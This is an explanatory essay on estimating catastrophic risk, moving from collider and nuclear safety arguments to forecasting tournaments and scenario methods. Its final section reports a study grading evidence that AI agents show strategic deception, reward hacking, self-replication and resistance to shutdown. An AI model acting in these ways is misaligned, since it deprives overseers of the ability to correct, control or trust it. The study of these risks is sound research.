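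The Castle Bravo nuclear test of March 1954 is an example of a prediction based on a faulty model. Its designers at Los Alamos were excellent physicists who knew that lives were at stake. They predicted an explosion equal to 4 to 8 million tons of TNT, but it was equal to 15 million. They understood the nuclear physics, but had left out the reactions of one ingredient, lithium-7, which supplied most of the energy. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the boat's crew died.

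The most ordinary errors in a risk estimate are mistakes in calculation. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one program produced figures in imperial units and another treated them as metric. Ord and colleagues found no statistics on slips in risk assessments, so they looked at hospitals, where staff get roughly 1 to 2% of drug doses wrong despite strong reasons to be careful. Risk analysts have more time and are probably better at arithmetic, so Ord and colleagues think 1 in 1,000 is a reasonable guess for the chance of an error in each simple calculation.

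Someone else who repeats the work will catch many calculation errors, and a rival group using a different model may find faults in the original one. A gap in the theory everyone uses is much harder to find. A team may also build a model that gives the answer it hopes for, whether the team wants to run the experiment or stop it.

### The particle colliders

Particle colliders are the best-documented case of experts trying to prove that something will not destroy the world. They smash particles together at nearly the speed of light, and experts have seriously analyzed three fears about them. If space is in an unstable state, a collision could start a bubble of more stable vacuum that would expand at the speed of light and destroy everything it reached. A collision might produce a "strangelet", a clump of hypothetical matter that would convert ordinary atoms into more of itself. Or it might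 create a tiny black hole that swallowed the Earth.

The standard reply, which Hansson mentions, is that cosmic rays cause collisions at least as violent, and the Earth, the Moon and the stars have survived them for billions of years. But a cosmic ray hits a particle at rest, so whatever it creates keeps moving at great speed and may pass through a planet without doing anything. When two beams meet head-on in a collider, their products can be left almost at a standstill.

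In 1999, before the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider (RHIC) opened at Brookhaven in New York, Dar and colleagues tried to close this gap for strangelets. They considered cosmic rays that collide with each other in open space, where magnetic fields would slow any strangelets produced until newly forming stars absorbed them. If these strangelets were common and dangerous, astronomers would see more exploding stars than they do. The team concluded that the risk was below 2 in a billion per year of operation. Ord and colleagues count about 30 steps in this argument. Even if each step had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of error, the chance of an error somewhere would be about 0.3%, which is more than a million times the calculated risk.

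Adrian Kent, a physicist at Cambridge, found a more basic fault in how scientists used such results. Kent (2003) recounts in *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* that Busza and colleagues used the survival of the Moon to derive several limits on the RHIC risk, some from more cautious assumptions than others. They first wrote that limits of about 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 50,000 left "a comfortable margin of error". They withdrew the remark after Kent objected, and tightened the limits tenfold. Kent multiplied these limits and Dar's by the 6 billion people then alive. Dar's main limit allowed up to 120 expected deaths over ten years of operation, and the most cautious Moon limit allowed 60,000.

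These figures are upper limits, and Kent is careful to say that they are not estimates. The Moon's survival is consistent with a risk of exactly zero, which is what accepted theory implies. But someone who offers the limit alone as reassurance has to be willing to go ahead even if the true risk is as high as the limit. (In 2015 Kent corrected his own paper, in which he had accidentally doubled one of the probabilities. The slip did not affect his conclusion.)

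*How Unlikely is a Doomsday Catastrophe?* (Tegmark and Bostrom, 2005) describes another flaw in the cosmic ray argument. Nobody can observe the destruction of their own planet. Even if such disasters destroyed a typical region of the universe every 10,000 years, any observers would live in a region that had escaped so far. The Earth's survival is therefore much weaker evidence that such disasters are rare than it appears. Ord and colleagues point out that RHIC had been running for five years before anyone addressed this flaw.

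Tegmark and Bostrom used evidence from objects whose destruction would not have killed us, such as other planets and very old stars, rather than from the Earth's survival. This does not work for vacuum decay, because the bubble would reach us at the same moment we could first see it. For that case they used the fact that the Earth formed about 9 billion years after the Big Bang. If vacuum decay were frequent, few regions of space would last that long, and most observers would live on planets that formed earlier. They concluded that such catastrophes happen less than once in a billion years. The Brookhaven safety report suggested that nature triggers them at least 1,000 times as often as colliders do, which gave a limit for colliders of one in a trillion per year.

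Kent's *Comments on an argument of Tegmark and Bostrom* identified problems with this repair. If a hazard can only strike a planet that already exists, an early planet and a late one have the same chance of lasting until observers evolve, so the Earth's late formation is not evidence about the hazard. This objection is weaker for vacuum decay, which would also destroy the space where a planet was going to form, and the extended version of Tegmark and Bostrom's paper uses the formation date only for vacuum decay. Kent also noted that under cautious assumptions the factor of 1,000 could be as low as 10, which would make the limit 1 in 10 billion per year, or 0.6 expected deaths annually instead of 0.006.

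None of these errors gave any reason to think that the colliders were dangerous. But physicists working on a question of the greatest importance produced a series of arguments that needed correcting, which is hard to reconcile with a 1 in a billion chance of a flaw.

### An argument in layers

The main worry about the Large Hadron Collider (LHC) near Geneva was black holes. *Astrophysical implications of hypothetical stable TeV-scale black holes* (Giddings and Mangano, 2008) answers it with several arguments, each made on the assumption that the previous one fails.

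The LHC could make black holes only if space has extra dimensions that greatly strengthen gravity at short distances, which most physicists consider unlikely. Even then, the black holes should evaporate, as Stephen Hawking predicted, in about a billionth of a billionth of a billionth of a second.

If Hawking was wrong and black holes do not evaporate, most of those made in a particle collider would still begin with an electric charge. Charged black holes made by cosmic rays would have stopped inside the Earth or the Sun, and both have survived. A dangerous black hole would therefore have to lose its charge without evaporating. Both processes follow from similar quantum principles, so it is very hard to devise a theory that allows only the loss of charge.

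If such a theory is true anyway, how fast the black hole would grow depends on the distance beyond which gravity behaves normally. If that distance is less than about 20 billionths of a metre, the black hole would need longer than the Sun's remaining life to harm the Earth. If it is more than about 1.5 billionths of a metre, black holes made by cosmic rays would already have consumed white dwarfs, the dense remnants of dead stars, that still exist after more than a billion years. The two ranges overlap, so they cover every case.

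White dwarfs are useful here because they are dense enough to stop a fast, neutral black hole that would pass straight through the Earth. Their loss would not have harmed us, so this evidence also avoids Tegmark and Bostrom's selection effect. But strong magnetic fields can slow the incoming cosmic rays too much for a fair comparison, as Johnson (2009) explains in *The Black Hole Case*, a study of the lawsuits against the LHC. This problem weakened the argument from neutron stars, which are even denser, and ruled out many white dwarfs. Giddings and Mangano found only eight white dwarfs that met their conditions.

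Ord and colleagues praise the use of several independent arguments, because a disaster would require all of them to fail. If three independent arguments each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, the chance that all three are flawed is 1 in a billion. Real arguments are seldom fully independent, since the same physicists build them from much the same physics, and one misunderstanding could undermine several at once.

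They still thought that the safety report should not be the last word, and used some illustrative numbers to explain why. Suppose that society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths from the LHC. With 6.5 billion people alive, the probability of disaster could not exceed about 1.5 in 10 million. Now suppose that only one argument in 10,000 of this quality has a serious flaw. The chance of disaster given a flaw would have to be below 0.15%:

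0.00000015 ÷ 0.0001 = 0.0015

They knew of no argument that it was that low, and thought it too bold to assume so without one. A physicist could fairly reply that 0.15% is generous for an event that would contradict so much else we know. The disagreement is about P(X|not-A), which the safety report did not address.

### Would an atomic bomb set fire to the air?

At a meeting in Berkeley in 1942, the physicist Edward Teller asked whether the heat of an atomic bomb could make nitrogen nuclei in the air fuse, releasing energy that would fuse others until the whole atmosphere had burned. Hans Bethe did the calculations and found this "just incredibly unlikely", he said in an interview reprinted in Horgan (2015), *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*. But *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024) notes that nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so the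 physicists could not call it impossible. The first test went ahead in July 1945.

Teller, Emil Konopinski and Cloyd Marvin wrote up the argument in a secret report the following year. They compared the energy fusion would add to the hot air with the energy the air would lose as radiation. They did not know the true fusion rate, so they made very pessimistic assumptions about it. The losses were greater than the gains at every temperature. The ratio of losses to gains, which they called the safety factor, fell as the air got hotter, reaching about 1.6 at around a hundred billion degrees. According to Wiescher and Langanke, a nuclear explosion heats the air to only a few million degrees.

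Assuming the worst about an unknown quantity protects well against getting that quantity wrong, but not against leaving something out of the model. The three physicists acknowledged this. Kent notes that they mentioned a "distant probability" that the air might burn in some more complicated way, and called for further work because their argument was complex and had no satisfactory experimental basis. In the early 1950s Oak Ridge National Laboratory built an accelerator to measure the reactions. Nitrogen turned out to fuse less readily than the report had assumed. The measurements reduced the chance of a flaw in the argument more than another round of calculation from the same assumptions could have.

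The group behind the ignition study had a mixed record on related questions. Toby Ord observes in *The Precipice* (2020) that it also judged that lithium-7 would not ignite, a mistake that the Castle Bravo test exposed.

The episode also produced a famous number that no known calculation supports. In 1959 the novelist Pearl Buck reported that Arthur Compton, one of the project's leaders, would have stopped the test if the chance of global catastrophe had been more than three in a million, and that the calculated figure was slightly lower. Kent could not see how anyone had calculated this, since the 1946 report contains no probability. He asked Bethe, who thought that Compton had made the figure up "off the top of his head" and that it was far too large. Horgan's article gives the figure as one in three million, about a ninth of the original.

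### Does the correction prove too much?

Doubt about an argument can lower a middling estimate of the risk as easily as raise it. But as with the cancer risk, doubt can raise an estimate of one in a billion much more than it can lower it, because the estimate is already close to zero.

Another worry is that the correction might rule out every action, because nobody can prove that dropping a pencil will not destroy the world. Ord and colleagues reply that a falling pencil has no plausible way to cause a catastrophe, and that the world seems just as likely to end if nobody drops it. This is Hansson's test of alternative effects again. It lets us dismiss the risk from the pencil but not from the colliders, because physicists could describe in some detail how a collider might do harm.

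The correction also applies to itself, as Ord and colleagues cheerfully admit. Suppose there is a 90% chance that their reasoning is wrong and that people should take reports at face value:

(0.9 × 1/1,000,000,000) + (0.1 × 1/1,000,000) ≈ 1/10,000,000

A reader who is very sceptical of the method should still raise the reported figure about a hundredfold.

The most serious difficulty is that P(X|not-A) is largely guesswork. The table varies only this quantity, keeping the reported probability at one in a billion and the chance of a flaw at 1 in 1,000.

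| Chance of catastrophe if the argument is flawed | Overall probability |
|---|---|
| 1 in 10 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 in a million |
| 1 in a million | 2 in a billion |
| 1 in a billion | 1 in a billion |

Ord and colleagues accept that people have very little idea how probable a disaster would be if the argument for safety were flawed. They reply that anyone who calls the risk acceptable needs this probability to be low, and so should give a reason for thinking it is. That seems right, but such reasons often exist. A flawed argument can have a true conclusion, as the collider arguments apparently did. If one argument for safety fails, people can still use whatever else they know about the hazard. For atmospheric ignition, this included Bethe's separate calculation and the great difficulty physicists later had in starting fusion on purpose. For a new pathogen, it might be very little.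 The formula cannot settle how much risk remains, but people can use it to decide what to investigate. They can ask how likely the disaster would be without the favoured argument, and look for a second argument that does not share its assumptions. Ord and colleagues also recommend that one team assess the risk as objectively as it can while a second plays devil's advocate and tries to demonstrate a danger, with each criticising the other's work.

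### What humanity's survival can show

For most existential risks there is no equivalent of the theory of gravity. One source of evidence that needs very little theory is the fact that humanity is still here. If natural hazards had a constant annual probability p of causing extinction, the chance of surviving 200,000 years, roughly the age of our species, would be:

(1 − p)^200,000

*An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction* (Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall, 2019) uses the length of time humanity has survived to limit how high the risk of natural extinction could be. If the annual probability of extinction were 1 in 14,000, the chance of *Homo sapiens* surviving for 200,000 years would be less than one in a million. At 1 in 87,000, it would be about 10%. The paper concludes that the annual probability is almost certainly below the first figure and likely below the second.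 The longer record of the whole genus *Homo* suggests an annual probability below 1 in 870,000, or about 1 in 8,700 per century. The method covers every natural hazard, including those nobody has thought of.

The selection effect applies here too, because an extinct species cannot examine its own record. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues consider it unlikely to affect their results much. The limits are also consistent with evidence that depends less on our own survival, such as how long other mammal species last and how often mass extinctions occur.

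Our ancestors' survival does not put a similar limit on the risk from hazards they did not face. Nuclear weapons have existed for 81 years. That record only makes it unlikely that they have carried an annual extinction risk above about 1 in 35, the level at which humanity would have had a 10% chance of surviving this long. A technology that does not exist yet has no record at all.

### Fault trees and chains of steps

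Engineers who cannot count past disasters often break a disaster into smaller failures they can count. A fault tree starts from the unwanted event and works backward through the combinations of failures that could cause it. An event tree starts from an initial fault, such as a burst pipe, and works forward through what might happen next. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) traces the first large-scale use of both to a 1975 study of American nuclear reactors.

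Leaving out a possible cause of disaster is another form of argument failure. Suppose a reactor core melts only if two pumps fail in the same year, and each has a 1 in 100 chance of failing that year. If the failures are independent, the annual chance of a meltdown is 1 in 10,000. But if the engineers forgot about floods, and a flood with a 1 in 1,000 annual chance would disable both pumps, the true risk is about eleven times what they calculated.

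The method therefore works best when engineers can list the ways a system can fail. Jackson and colleagues doubt that anyone can do this for advanced AI systems, which have general abilities and operate in open-ended settings. European rules call for "state of the art" risk modelling of the most advanced systems, but there is no agreement on what that is.

A simpler approach is to multiply the probabilities of the steps that lead to a catastrophe. Bates did this for loss of control over AI in *'Dissolving' AI Risk* and arrived at about 1.6%. He also warned that averages mislead when the estimate for each step could be wrong by several orders of magnitude. Suppose a catastrophe requires three steps, and the probability of each is equally likely to be 90% or 1%. The average for each step is 45.5%, so the average risk of catastrophe is about 9%. Yet the risk is below 1% in seven of the eight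 combinations and 73% in the other. Bates prefers to report the whole spread, which is more informative and shows how valuable it would be to find out which case is real. But someone who has to decide before finding out, and who goes by expected value, should still use the 9%.

In 2020, Beard, Rowe and Fox reviewed ten methods of estimating existential risk and found that none was best for every purpose. They also complained that researchers often relied on poor versions of a method when better ones were available. Seth Baum replied that easier methods tend to give worse results, and that only some decisions require a probability. For example, if a cheap precaution would be worthwhile at any plausible level of risk, there is little reason to refine the estimate.

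### Asking the experts

One of the easier ways to estimate the probability of an existential risk is to ask people who have studied the subject. The largest such exercise was the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that the 169 participants were 89 experts and 80 "superforecasters", people with a record of unusually accurate short-range predictions. They went through four stages of forecasting and discussion. The organisers could not reward a correct prediction of human extinction after the event, so they also rewarded participants for written arguments that made other people's forecasts more accurate.

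The two groups did not reach agreement. The median expert put the probability of human extinction by 2100 at 6%, and the median superforecaster at 1%. For extinction caused by AI, the medians were 3% among AI experts and 0.38% among superforecasters. The experts knew more about the hazards, but people who already fear a hazard are more likely to make a career of studying it. The superforecasters had proven their skill, but only on questions that resolve within months or a few years. Their lower estimates may partly reflect how hard it is to kill everyone. *Extinction of the human species* notes that a catastrophe would have to kill nearly everyone across a wide range of environments and leave the survivors unable to sustain themselves.

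The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* covers the 38 short-range questions that had answers by the middle of 2025. Experts and superforecasters did about equally well overall, and both groups underestimated progress in AI. The institute's summary, *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, adds that the superforecasters underestimated it by more, and that language models scored well above expectations on tests of mathematics and general knowledge. This is a reason to raise a low estimate of AI risk to the extent that it rested on an expectation of slow progress. It does not help much in judging whether a very capable system would kill everyone, because a forecaster may be right or wrong about that for different reasons.

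In a later project, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed sharply about AI. The concerned group put the chance of an existential catastrophe caused by AI by 2100 at 20%, more than 160 times the sceptical group's estimate of 0.12%. The average of the two, about 10%, would not represent either group's view. The groups worked together to find questions that would be settled by 2030 and whose answers would do most to change their minds.

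### Should anyone put a number on it?

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, think governments should not act on estimates of this risk. A probability can rest on the frequency of similar past events, as an insurer's does, or on a well-tested theory, as an astronomer's does. They argue that estimates of AI extinction have neither basis, only personal judgement, and that a number makes this judgement look like a measurement, so "speculation gets laundered through pseudo-quantification". A good record on ordinary questions also cannot show that a forecaster is reliable about an event that happens at most once.

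Compton's figure of three in a million began as a remark, but people came to treat it as the result of a calculation. Decades later they were still repeating it, sometimes incorrectly.

The philosopher Richard Yetter Chappell takes the opposite view in his essay *Refusing to Quantify is Refusing to Think*. The collider debate offers some support for this. The words "a comfortable margin of error" sounded reassuring until Kent multiplied the limit by the world's population, which was possible only because the limit was a number. *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor by an employee of the forecasting platform Metaculus, adds that probabilities let people check who predicts well and can be used alongside scenarios and other tools. The tournament only partly supports this. Its scoring showed who had underestimated AI progress but did little to resolve the disagreement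 about extinction.

The two sides are partly answering different questions. Chappell's slogan is most convincing as advice about thinking, because someone who has to write down 0.1% or 10% can't leave it at "unlikely", and others can ask for the reasons. Narayanan and Kapoor are most convincing about what justifies government restrictions. A government that restricts what people may do owes them a justification they can examine. The median of a survey doesn't provide one, but the steps and evidence behind an estimate might, if others can inspect them.

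The objection that nobody can justify an estimate of 20% applies equally to 0.12%, and a policy that ignores the hazard relies on its probability being low. Even 0.12% is about ten times the likely upper limit on the probability of natural extinction over a century. But that limit comes from a record of roughly two million years, while the 0.12% comes from the opinions of a small group of people, so a ranking of the two hazards is only as reliable as the group's judgement.

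## What can imagined scenarios tell us about a danger?

Risk analysts can estimate the probability of a particular failure only if someone has thought of it. In the nuclear reactor example, the engineers had the right figures for both pumps but missed most of the risk because they forgot about floods. One way to find such gaps is to write scenarios. A scenario describes a sequence of events leading from the present to an outcome, and people use it to explore what could happen rather than to predict what will.

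### Outcomes nobody has listed

In many fields, people already know nearly everything that can go wrong. *Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a new drug that might damage the liver. Doctors know what liver damage looks like and what it does to patients, so they mainly need to find out how often the drug causes it. Many possible harms from advanced AI have not happened, and some have not been imagined. Analysts may also assume that nothing worse can happen than the worst event on record, a habit the writer Nassim Taleb calls the Lucretius problem.

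An analyst can set aside some probability for dangers that nobody has imagined. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues used humanity's survival to estimate limits on natural extinction risk, and those limits include natural hazards that nobody has thought of. But a probability for unknown dangers doesn't help anyone decide which precautions to take.

The philosopher Hans Jonas went further and argued that people have a duty to picture the distant effects of technology. In *Technology and Responsibility* (1973), he observed that all earlier ethics took human nature as fixed and the range of human action as narrow. People could behave well without knowing much about the future because most of what they did affected only those around them. Modern technology affects the whole planet for generations, so Jonas held that people must seek knowledge on the same scale as their power. He expected them to fall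 short, since the power to act grows faster than the power to predict, and thought their decisions should take this gap into account.

In *The Imperative of Responsibility* (1979), Jonas argued that people can be warned of humanity's ruin only by imagining it, because it has never happened. They also have to let the picture move them, because harm to people who do not yet exist arouses no fear by itself. Jonas called this the "heuristics of fear". According to *A Reading of the conception of man in Hans Jonas’ works* (2004), he believed that people notice the value of something only when it is in danger of disappearing. Someone who pictures a society that uses drugs to keep everyone docile may discover how much they value freedom, even if such a drug is unlikely ever to exist.

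But Jonas also wanted to use these pictures to make decisions. He argued that when all of humanity is at stake, people should give a prophecy of doom more weight than a prophecy of bliss, because nobody has the right to gamble with everyone's existence. This step is harder to defend, because if giving up a technology could also end in disaster, there are prophecies of doom on both sides and his rule gives no way to choose between them.

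People may also fail to address a danger after somebody has imagined it. *Foresight-and Hindsight*, a chapter of the 9/11 Commission's 2004 report on the attacks of 11 September 2001, lists failures in imagination, policy, capabilities and management. Several people had nonetheless imagined an airliner being used as a weapon. In 1998, American intelligence received an uncorroborated report that some Libyans wanted to fly an aircraft into the World Trade Center. The same year, the White House official Richard Clarke ran an exercise in which terrorists filled a small jet with explosives and flew it towards Washington. The officials taking part found no clear way to stop it. In 1999, analysts at the Federal Aviation Administration described a "suicide hijacking operation" but considered it unlikely, because the hijackers would have no opportunity to bargain for the release of prisoners. Military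 planners also considered an exercise in which a hijacked airliner hit the Pentagon, but dropped it, partly because it seemed too unrealistic.

But nobody had turned these ideas into a plan. The CIA's Counterterrorist Center never analysed how terrorists might use an aircraft as a weapon. The commission believed that such an analysis would soon have shown that the attackers' main difficulty was finding someone who could fly a large jet and was willing to die. Investigators could then have watched for suspects taking flying lessons. The commission concluded that governments need a way of "routinizing, even bureaucratizing, the exercise of imagination".

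The commission acknowledged that this is easier to see in hindsight. Clarke testified that a warning about suicide hijackings would have been one more speculative theory among tens of thousands, probably hundreds of thousands, of warnings. Officials had plenty of scenarios but also needed a way to decide which ones deserved further work.

### Does being able to imagine something show that it is possible?

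Philosophers disagree about whether imagination is a guide to what is possible. In *Is Conceivability a Guide to Possibility?* (1993), Stephen Yablo argued that it is, though a fallible one. For Yablo, people conceive of something when they imagine a situation in which they take it to be true, which requires more than noticing no contradiction in the idea. This gives them some reason to believe that it is possible, but they may later learn something that shows they were wrong.

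Peter van Inwagen was more sceptical in *Modal Epistemology* (1998). He accepted that people know many everyday possibilities, such as that a table could have stood in another part of the room, but doubted that imagination is reliable about anything far from ordinary experience. His example was transparent iron. We can easily picture a scientist accepting a Nobel Prize for inventing it and holding up a clear lump to applause, but then we are imagining only people who think they have transparent iron. To imagine the metal itself, we would have to work out, in as much detail as a physicist would, how iron could let light through.

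Many disaster stories are like that prize ceremony. A novelist can describe cities emptied by an escaped mirror bacterium without knowing what the organism ate or why the immune system failed to stop it. The story may convey how terrible this would be, but it is not evidence that the organism could do it. Cooper and Sweere's account is closer to what van Inwagen asked for, because it explains which defences would fail and why, and other biologists can check each claim.

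Yablo and van Inwagen asked whether things could have been a certain way at all, which is a weaker question than whether they may actually turn out that way. In *How to Make Possibility Safe for Empiricists*, Norton holds that, apart from logical possibility, the only defensible notion of the possible is what our evidence positively allows. On this view, people can use imagination to come up with a possibility, but they need evidence to establish it.

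Betz applied a similar idea to predictions. Betz (2010), in *What’s the worst case?*, asks how scientists can identify the worst case for a system such as the global climate, for which they often have no reliable probabilities. If they count only the outcomes that they have shown to be possible, they may miss the worst one. If they count every outcome that they have not ruled out, they have to include any disaster that someone can describe. Betz's solution is to keep different kinds of possibility apart. Curry (2019), a climate scientist, explains that "possible" here means consistent with the relevant background knowledge. A hypothesis that someone has put forward can then have one of three statuses:

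- **Verified:** someone has shown that it is consistent with what is known.
- **Refuted:** someone has shown that it is inconsistent with what is known.
- **Open:** nobody has shown either.

A verified possibility may be unlikely and may never happen. When the asteroid 2024 YR4 had a 3.1% chance of hitting the Earth, astronomers could calculate orbits that fitted every observation and ended in a collision. The collision was a verified possibility until later observations ruled it out. The claim that polywater existed was open when chemists first debated it, and they later refuted it. The claim that a mirror bacterium could kill everyone is still open.

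An open possibility can also be a real possibility, since there may be good evidence for parts of a scenario before anyone has verified the whole. Verification is demanding because the hypothesis has to fit all relevant knowledge. A climate model's output verifies a possibility only if the model is adequate for the purpose, which *Accounting for Possibilities in Decision Making* calls a non-trivial assumption. The model may leave out a process that would have prevented the outcome.

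The classification can greatly affect policy. A government that prepared only for verified possibilities would ignore mirror bacteria, while one that prepared for every open possibility would have to act on the endless mere possibility arguments that Hansson criticised. Betz notes Hansson's point that where the line is drawn between the possible and the impossible can influence a decision as much as the choice of decision rule. An outcome also can't be classified until someone has imagined it.

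### How people build scenarios

Modern scenario analysis began in the 1950s at the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that worked for the US Air Force. Nobody had fought a war in which both sides had nuclear weapons, so Herman Kahn wrote out how one might start, escalate and end. The term "scenario" came from the film industry. Kahn's calm discussion of tens of millions of deaths in *On Thermonuclear War* (1960) appalled many readers. He argued that refusing to think about such a war would not prevent it. He used scenarios to draw attention to causes and to the points where someone could choose differently.

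In the early 1970s, Pierre Wack and his colleagues brought scenario planning to the oil company Shell. Most of the industry expected demand and supply to keep growing steadily. Wack's team considered the point of view of the oil-producing countries and noticed that some were earning more than they could usefully spend, so they had little reason to pump more. The team's scenarios included a sharp rise in the price of oil, and the price roughly quadrupled in the winter of 1973–74.

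Wack later wrote that the team's first scenarios had been of little use because they only set out uncertainties that managers already knew about. The later ones challenged managers' assumptions and separated what was still uncertain from what was already bound to happen. Wack gave the example of heavy rain in the upper Ganges basin, after which people can be sure that a flood will reach the towns downstream within days. Shell's success is the most famous argument for scenarios, but it is a single case, told mostly by the people involved, and nobody keeps a comparable record of scenario exercises that achieved nothing.

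Peter Schwartz, who succeeded Wack at Shell, described the method in *The Art of the Long View* (1991). Its main steps are as follows, with mirror bacteria as the example:

1. Choose the decision, such as whether governments should ban work on a mirror cell.
2. List the forces that affect it, such as the cost of making mirror molecules, the demand for new medicines and the level of trust between governments.
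3. Pick out the forces that are both most important and most uncertain. These might be whether a mirror cell could feed itself outdoors and whether governments would cooperate.
4. Combine them into a few very different futures. Two uncertainties with two outcomes each give four.
5. Write each future as a story in which every event has a cause.
6. Test the decision against all the stories, and list early signs that would show which one is coming true.

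A forecaster tries to say what will happen, or how likely it is, and others can score the answer. Someone who builds a set of scenarios writes several stories that cannot all come true, and the exercise succeeds if it helps people notice something they would have missed. Details are useful for this, because they show where someone could intervene, but each added detail makes it less likely that the whole story will come true. Suppose a story has ten steps, and each has an 80% chance of happening if the previous ones have happened:

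0.8^10 ≈ 0.11

The full story has only about an 11% chance of happening, but the danger itself may be much more likely because other sequences of events can lead to the same outcome. Psychologists have found that added detail can make a story seem more likely, so readers often overestimate the chance of a detailed one.

Scenarios may also leave gaps if they start from the stories people already tell. Jackson and colleagues describe a more systematic approach to AI, developed by Wisakanto and colleagues. Assessors go through a system's capabilities, knowledge, access and the areas of life it could affect. For each, they ask what harm could result if the system worked well, and if it worked badly. This makes it harder to overlook a whole category, though the assessors still have to think of the particular harms. Jackson and colleagues add that scenarios of AI catastrophe have become more sophisticated,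 but there are few methods for assigning probabilities to them.

### Separating the writers from the underwriters

Carpenter and colleagues propose a procedure they call dark speculation. One group writes detailed scenarios of catastrophe, and a separate group of insurance underwriters estimates how likely each one is and how much damage it would do.

The idea for dark speculation comes from an existing exercise, in which the US government's terrorism-insurance programme asks insurers to estimate their losses from attacks that have never happened. In one scenario, a car bomb containing radioactive caesium explodes at a particular street corner in Atlanta at 11 a.m. on a Tuesday. The instructions specify the strength and direction of the wind and the area that the radioactive material reaches, so each insurer can check which of its customers have buildings or employees there. The insurers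 estimate only their losses. Dark speculation would also require an estimate of how likely the attack is, which is harder.

Carpenter and colleagues divide possible catastrophes into those nobody has imagined, those somebody has imagined but that have not happened, and those that have happened. Events would eventually reveal all the unimagined ones, but speculation is meant to find them sooner. In each round of speculation, an agency writes a scenario and sends it to underwriters, who estimate its probability over some period and the losses it would cause. The agency combines these estimates with what is known about real catastrophes, publishes the result and writes the next scenario.

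The formal model comes from insurance mathematics. For each kind of catastrophe, λ is the expected number of events per year and ξ is the average loss per event, so the expected annual loss is λ × ξ. Suppose the underwriters expect one event every 1,000 years, with an average loss of $50 billion:

1/1,000 × $50 billion = $50 million per year

Now consider an analyst who does not speculate systematically and notices only a fraction π of this risk. The analyst's estimate is too low by:

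(1 − π) × λ × ξ

If π is 0.2, the analyst counts $10 million and misses $40 million. When there are several kinds of catastrophe, the amounts missed add up. The analyst also underestimates how much losses could vary. Carpenter and colleagues show that speculation is most valuable in the early rounds and when casual observers are slow to think of the dangers on their own.

These results depend heavily on the model's measuring the analyst's error against the underwriters' estimate rather than the true risk. If the underwriters have overestimated the risk tenfold, the true expected loss is $5 million a year, and the analyst who counted $10 million is much closer to it than the underwriters with their $50 million. The model allows for mistakes about the size of losses, but assumes that overestimates and underestimates balance out. That is a strong assumption about an event nobody has seen, since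 there are no insurance claims to reveal a bias that all the underwriters share.

Carpenter and colleagues consider a version of this problem in which the underwriters are as frightened as the writers. They may then give such a high estimate that a regulator bans a technology without good reason, and someone who had never heard the scenario might make a better decision. Keeping the two groups apart is meant to prevent this, because the writers can describe the worst they can think of and the underwriters can still answer that it will almost certainly never happen. But separation helps only if the underwriters are good at recognising far-fetched catastrophes. The model assumes that their errors about probability shrink as the catastrophe gets larger. The opposite seems at least as plausible, because insurers have long experience of fires and storms but none of human extinction.

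The model also treats catastrophes as independent events, although one successful attack may encourage others, and the loss of a power grid could bring down the banks. Publishing scenarios is also dangerous, because terrorists could learn from them and an AI system with harmful aims might choose a method that humans had not imagined and prepared for. Carpenter and colleagues suggest keeping some scenarios secret from such systems, but this would make the scenarios harder to share and improve.

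A detailed scenario can be useful even if nobody agrees on its probability. In another example from *Dark Speculation*, a terrorist uses an AI system to help make a nerve agent and spreads it on the New York subway. This plan could be interrupted at several points: the AI company could detect the request, the authorities could monitor laboratories and their supplies, and the subway's operators could warn passengers. The 9/11 Commission found that this kind of analysis was missing. Carpenter and colleagues also warn that a regulator should not adopt the strictest possible rules merely because someone has imagined the end of the world.

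### Grading the evidence

Another approach is to grade the evidence for a scenario without estimating its probability. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula and colleagues, 2026) does this for a scenario in which AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own, escape human control. It identifies eight properties that would contribute to such an outcome and reviews 19 studies that tested AI systems for them. Some of the researchers work at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter control of advanced AI.

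Three of the researchers judged whether each study really measured the property, whether it covered all the property's important aspects, and whether the result would hold outside the experiment. They rated the study "reasonable", "proceed with caution" or "insufficient" on each question, and settled disagreements by majority vote.

A study is graded "speculative" if any of its scores is "insufficient", whatever it found. If most of its scores are "reasonable", its grade is "highly plausible" or "highly implausible", depending on whether the result is evidence for or against the property. If most are "proceed with caution", the grade is "weakly plausible" or "weakly implausible". The researchers then combined the studies of each property. A property is "speculative" if all its studies are, or if the evidence for and against it is evenly balanced.

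The table shows the results, along with the grades that stricter or more lenient scoring would have produced.

| Property | Assessments | Grade | Stricter scoring | More lenient scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agency: planning and acting independently | 3 | Weakly plausible | Speculative | Highly plausible |
| Autonomous replication: making and maintaining copies of itself | 2 | Speculative | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
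| Goal misgeneralisation: learning an unintended goal that fitted the training | 1 | Weakly plausible | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
| Persuasion | 2 | Weakly plausible | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
| Reward hacking: exploiting flaws in how it is scored | 2 | Weakly plausible | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
| Self-preservation: resisting shutdown | 2 | Weakly plausible | Speculative | Weakly plausible |
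| Situational awareness: using knowledge of itself and its circumstances | 6 | Weakly implausible | Highly implausible | Weakly plausible |
| Strategic deception | 7 | Weakly plausible | Weakly plausible | Highly plausible |

Uuk and colleagues summarise the overall evidence for loss of control as "weakly plausible", meaning that there is some evidence but it has significant weaknesses. They did not calculate this from the eight grades, since nobody knows how the properties would combine. They also stress that the grades are not probabilities, so "weakly plausible" does not mean that the danger is unlikely.

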